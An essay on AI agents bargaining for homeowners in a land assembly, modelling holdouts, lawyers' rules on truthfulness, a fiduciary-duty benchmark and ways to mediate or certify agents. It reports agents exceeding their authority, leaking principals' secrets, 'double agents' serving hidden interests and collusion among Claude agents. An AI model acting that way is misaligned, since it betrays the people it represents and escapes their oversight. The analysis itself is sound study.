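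Instructing an agent to give weight to other people's interests directly reduces its incentive to make the demand. If number 7 accepts $550,000, the other nine households and the developer gain $950,000 between them. If it demands $750,000 and succeeds, they gain $750,000, and if the demand fails, they gain nothing. A purely loyal agent makes the demand whenever the chance of success is above 20%. An agent that counts a dollar gained by anyone else as 10 cents needs a chance of about 45%, and one that counts it as 14 cents would not make the demand even with a 50% chance.

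When every owner has such an agent, the weight must be larger to make much difference. In the nine-owner example, let w be the weight on everyone else's gains, including the buyer's. Each agent chooses its price p to maximise

p(1 − P) + w[Y(1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2]

where P is the total price, Y is what the other owners ask, and the last term is the buyer's expected surplus. The best price satisfies (1 − w)(1 − P) = p + wY. All nine agents face the same condition, so the chance of a sale is (1 + 8w)/(10 − w).

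| Weight on others' gains | Each asks | Chance of a sale | Share of possible surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.18 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.31 | 48% |
| 0.47 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 25% |

If each agent counts a stranger's dollar as 10 cents (a weight of 0.10), the effect is about as large as that of the 10% tax on declared prices. Each agent would have to count it as 47 cents for the nine owners' combined asking price to fall to what a sole owner would ask.

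### What human representatives may say

Lawyers have bargained for decades under a limit on lying that has a large gap. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), which is typical of American rules, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone while representing a client. Under its official comment, however, estimates of price and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are not ordinarily statements of material fact, by the conventions of negotiation. Todd, in an ethics column for the District of Columbia Bar, writes that the rule "permits a degree of guile". Lawyers also have no general duty to tell the other side relevant facts.

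The American Bar Association's ethics committee confirmed in 2006 that parties may understate their willingness to make concessions and exaggerate their strengths, according to the Resolution Systems Institute's summary of the opinion, *Formal Opinion 06-439*. Spahn, a lawyer who summarises such opinions, repeats the committee's example of a party that insists on at least $200 but would take less. A human lawyer could therefore tell the developer that the family at number 7 will never sell for less than $750,000, even if the family would accept less. An AI agent that may not say this would have to meet a higher standard than lawyers do.

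If experienced negotiators don't believe lawyers who say their clients will refuse, as the usual defence of the convention holds, then nobody is misled, but lawyers whose clients really will refuse aren't believed either.

The convention also protects the developer. The Missouri comment applies it to the existence of an undisclosed principal, unless hiding the principal would amount to fraud, so a lawyer can usually buy houses without revealing who the client is.

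Lawyers face a stricter rule in court. If a judge asks about a client's settlement limit, the lawyer may decline to answer but may not answer falsely, according to the law firm CMM LLP. AI agents could follow a similar rule, posturing with each other but reporting honestly to a neutral program such as the one that runs Krier's bargaining club. Human practice only partly supports this, because the 2006 opinion's more lenient rule also covers mediation in which a neutral person talks to each side separately.

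In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on unnamed people who knew about the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment. 凤凰网 adds that the company is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, and considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid.

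The lawyers' rule on truthfulness has limited use here because it governs what a lawyer says, not whether the price is reasonable for the other side. A lawyer who demands $750,000 without lying and loses the sale has not broken the rule.

Anthropic has also explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. Such a document could show that the family had agreed to a limit, which would rebut the complaint that its agent had betrayed it. But a signed mandate that the family could not change might make holding out easier, by serving as the kind of commitment Schelling described.

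### What an agent owes its principal

Many AI agents aren't yet reliable enough for anyone to worry about excessive loyalty. Liu built SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations, to test five duties that American law places on human agents:

- An agent must be loyal, which here means never accepting terms worse than the principal's limit.
- It must act only within its authority and ask before going beyond it.
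- It must keep the principal's secrets, including the limit.
- It must be candid and make no false factual claims for the principal.
- It must be diligent, for example by appealing to a manager when a company refuses to discuss a refund.

The mandate contains two figures. For number 7, it might let the agent sign alone at $700,000 or more, require it to ask the family about any offer between $500,000 and $700,000, and forbid it to accept less. The family would then hear about an offer of $550,000, which the agent might otherwise refuse automatically. In 30% of the situations, the principal makes the limit stricter partway through.

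Liu counted a negotiation as a faithful success if it reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The 17 models had success rates from 6% to 75%, while a simple program written with some knowledge of the test succeeded 92% of the time. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one of these three duties. Of the agreements reached after a principal had made the limit stricter, 13% met the old limit but not the new one.

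No duty in the benchmark protects the neighbours, but the main score doesn't reward holding out either. To pass, an agent must reach an agreement whenever the mandate allows one, and Liu reports the quality of the price separately. An agent that got the family's approval and sold for $550,000 would pass, while one that lost the sale by insisting on $750,000 would fail. Training an agent on this score would probably produce a milder negotiator than a faithful advocate, who would risk losing the sale for a high enough price.

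Liu's attempts to improve one model also suggest which limits would be easiest to impose. Adding a checklist of duties to the prompt made no significant difference. A software guard removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not prevent leaks of secrets, because it checked only what the agent signed. A similar guard could stop an agent from signing a binding promise to refuse. Catching lies would require a program that reads the messages and has access to the true minimum. Inspecting a single deal could not reveal how much weight an agent gave to the neighbours.

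### The case for pure loyalty

Users already have reason to wonder whose interests their agent serves. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) describes "double agents" that appear to serve the user while favouring "shadow principals" such as advertisers or the company that built the model. An agent with only one goal is easier to check than one that is allowed to weigh other people's interests. If the agent for number 7 is allowed to weigh them and settles for $550,000, the family can't tell whether it gave way for the neighbours' sake or because the developer is one of the largest customers of the agent's maker.

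Limiting what agents may demand also raises the question of whether a software company has the authority to decide what a family gives up. At even odds, the demand for $750,000 is worth $75,000 to the family on average. An agent that declines to make it gives up that $75,000, and nobody elected the company that wrote its instructions. When a state takes a house, the owner can at least challenge the price in court. I would be surprised if many families accepted a software company's judgement instead, although a family that knowingly signed up for a limited agent would have less reason to complain.

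Limiting an agent's loyalty also leaves its owner open to exploitation. Suppose one of the nine owners has an agent that counts other people's gains at 25 cents in the dollar, and the other eight have purely loyal agents. By its own standard, the limited agent does best by asking only the minimum price. The others respond by raising their prices from 0.100 to 0.111, so the chance of a sale rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. The owner with the limited agent gives up its whole gain, and the other owners take most of what it gave up.

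An agent that weighs other people's losses must also find out what those losses are. The developer has an incentive to claim that failure would cost $5 million, whether or not that is true, so the problem of dishonest claims moves to the other side. If agents weigh other sellers' interests but not the buyer's, they behave like a cartel, which does harm when the sellers are rivals. This could happen, since Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

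### Why selfish owners might still want limits

All nine owners do better if all nine agents are limited. The table again uses a weight of 25 cents, and the agents can adjust their prices in response to each other.

| Agents | Chance of a sale | One owner expects | Each other owner expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All loyal | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| All limited | 0.31 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Only this owner's is loyal | 0.29 | 0.084 | 0.015 |
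| Only this owner's is limited | 0.11 | 0 | 0.012 |

Even selfish owners would vote for a weight of 47 cents, because that gives them the highest joint income. This answers part of the complaint about authority, since an agent maker that limited every agent would raise its users' expected gains. Such a limit would also reduce what Stocker and Lehr call "deadweight investments in bargaining position", because owners would have less reason to pay for ever stronger negotiators.

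The agreement would be harder to reach once owners knew their positions. A family that expects to sell last, after the developer has paid everyone else, may prefer that all agents be loyal, and a firm that owns awkward plots all over a city may prefer the same.

The limits won't last if users can freely switch to loyal agents. Each owner expects more from a loyal agent whatever the others choose, so the owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Once three of the nine have switched, the limited agents of the other six ask for nothing above the minimum price, which gives those six owners a strong reason to switch too. Some users may not bother, since ruthless instructions gained only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Anthropic's Project Swap. However, none of the book traders in Project Swap held a veto, so that result may not apply to owners who do.

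A conditional limit is more durable. Each agent could be instructed to weigh other people's interests only if all the other agents on the site did the same, and otherwise to bargain only for its own principal. As with a club that exists only if all nine join, an owner who broke away would expect 0.010 instead of 0.024. But the agents would have to verify each other's instructions, and the arrangement would end if even one owner preferred to bargain by telephone.

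Honesty may need less enforcement, because a household with a high minimum price wants the developer to believe its agent and so would choose one with a reputation for never lying. If enough such households did this, the developer would become suspicious of any household that chose an agent free to lie.

### Mediating the choice of agents

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agents as a game played before the bargaining starts. They argue that a mediator, meaning anyone who can shape that choice, should steer it towards better results for everyone.

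In their main example, two parties choose agents to negotiate a contract. The first party picks an expensive model or a cheap one. The second party has the same choice and can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the bargaining more efficient but also shifts power towards the second party. The first party always does better with the cheap model, and the second always does better with the cheap model and the tool.

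| Choice of agents | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Self-interest leads the parties to the first row, although both would prefer the second. If the platform bans the tool, they end up in the third row. The total rises, but the second party is 0.05 worse off and would oppose the ban unless the first party shared some of its 0.72 gain.

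Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from an existing set of two-party negotiations between language models. Two users each chose one of 13 models. Restricting both users to Google's Gemini models, excluding one old version, raised their combined payoff by 11%. Including the old version would have allowed another stable outcome that was worse than having no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, and paying users vouchers when both followed the recommendation, raised the combined payoff by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original combined payoff.

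Vouchers would not work for our nine owners. If everyone else's agent is limited, an owner gains 0.060 by switching to a loyal one, so vouchers that keep all nine from switching would cost 0.54 in total. The project is worth only 0.50 on average, even if every sale goes through. A mediator would have to ban the loyal agents or make the limits conditional.

### Who could enforce a limit

A trading platform can exclude anyone who uses a forbidden agent. Exclusion is a serious penalty in most markets, but not on our street, because the project fails if the developer refuses to deal with number 7's agent. An owner who can block the project can therefore also block the rule about agents.

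The companies that make agents could impose limits on their users, but each would gain customers by dropping those limits. Agreement among the largest companies would not be enough either, because anyone can download an open-weight model and write its instructions. All 17 models in Liu's benchmark are open-weight. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that bans may encourage workarounds and that poorly designed intervention can do more harm than good.

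Professional rules last because they bind the whole profession. A client in Missouri who wants a lawyer free to make false statements of material fact can't get one by switching firms. AI agents have no profession-wide rules yet. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams, and suggested that agents may need certification too, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. But the duty the researchers cite for American stockbrokers is to seek the best available price for the client, so certification could just as easily entrench pure loyalty as limit it.

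Land would be an easier market to start with than most, because the state already records every sale. A law could bar the land registry from recording sales negotiated by uncertified agents. The family at number 7 could still switch off their agent and demand $750,000 in person, but they would then have to take the phone calls and face the neighbours themselves.
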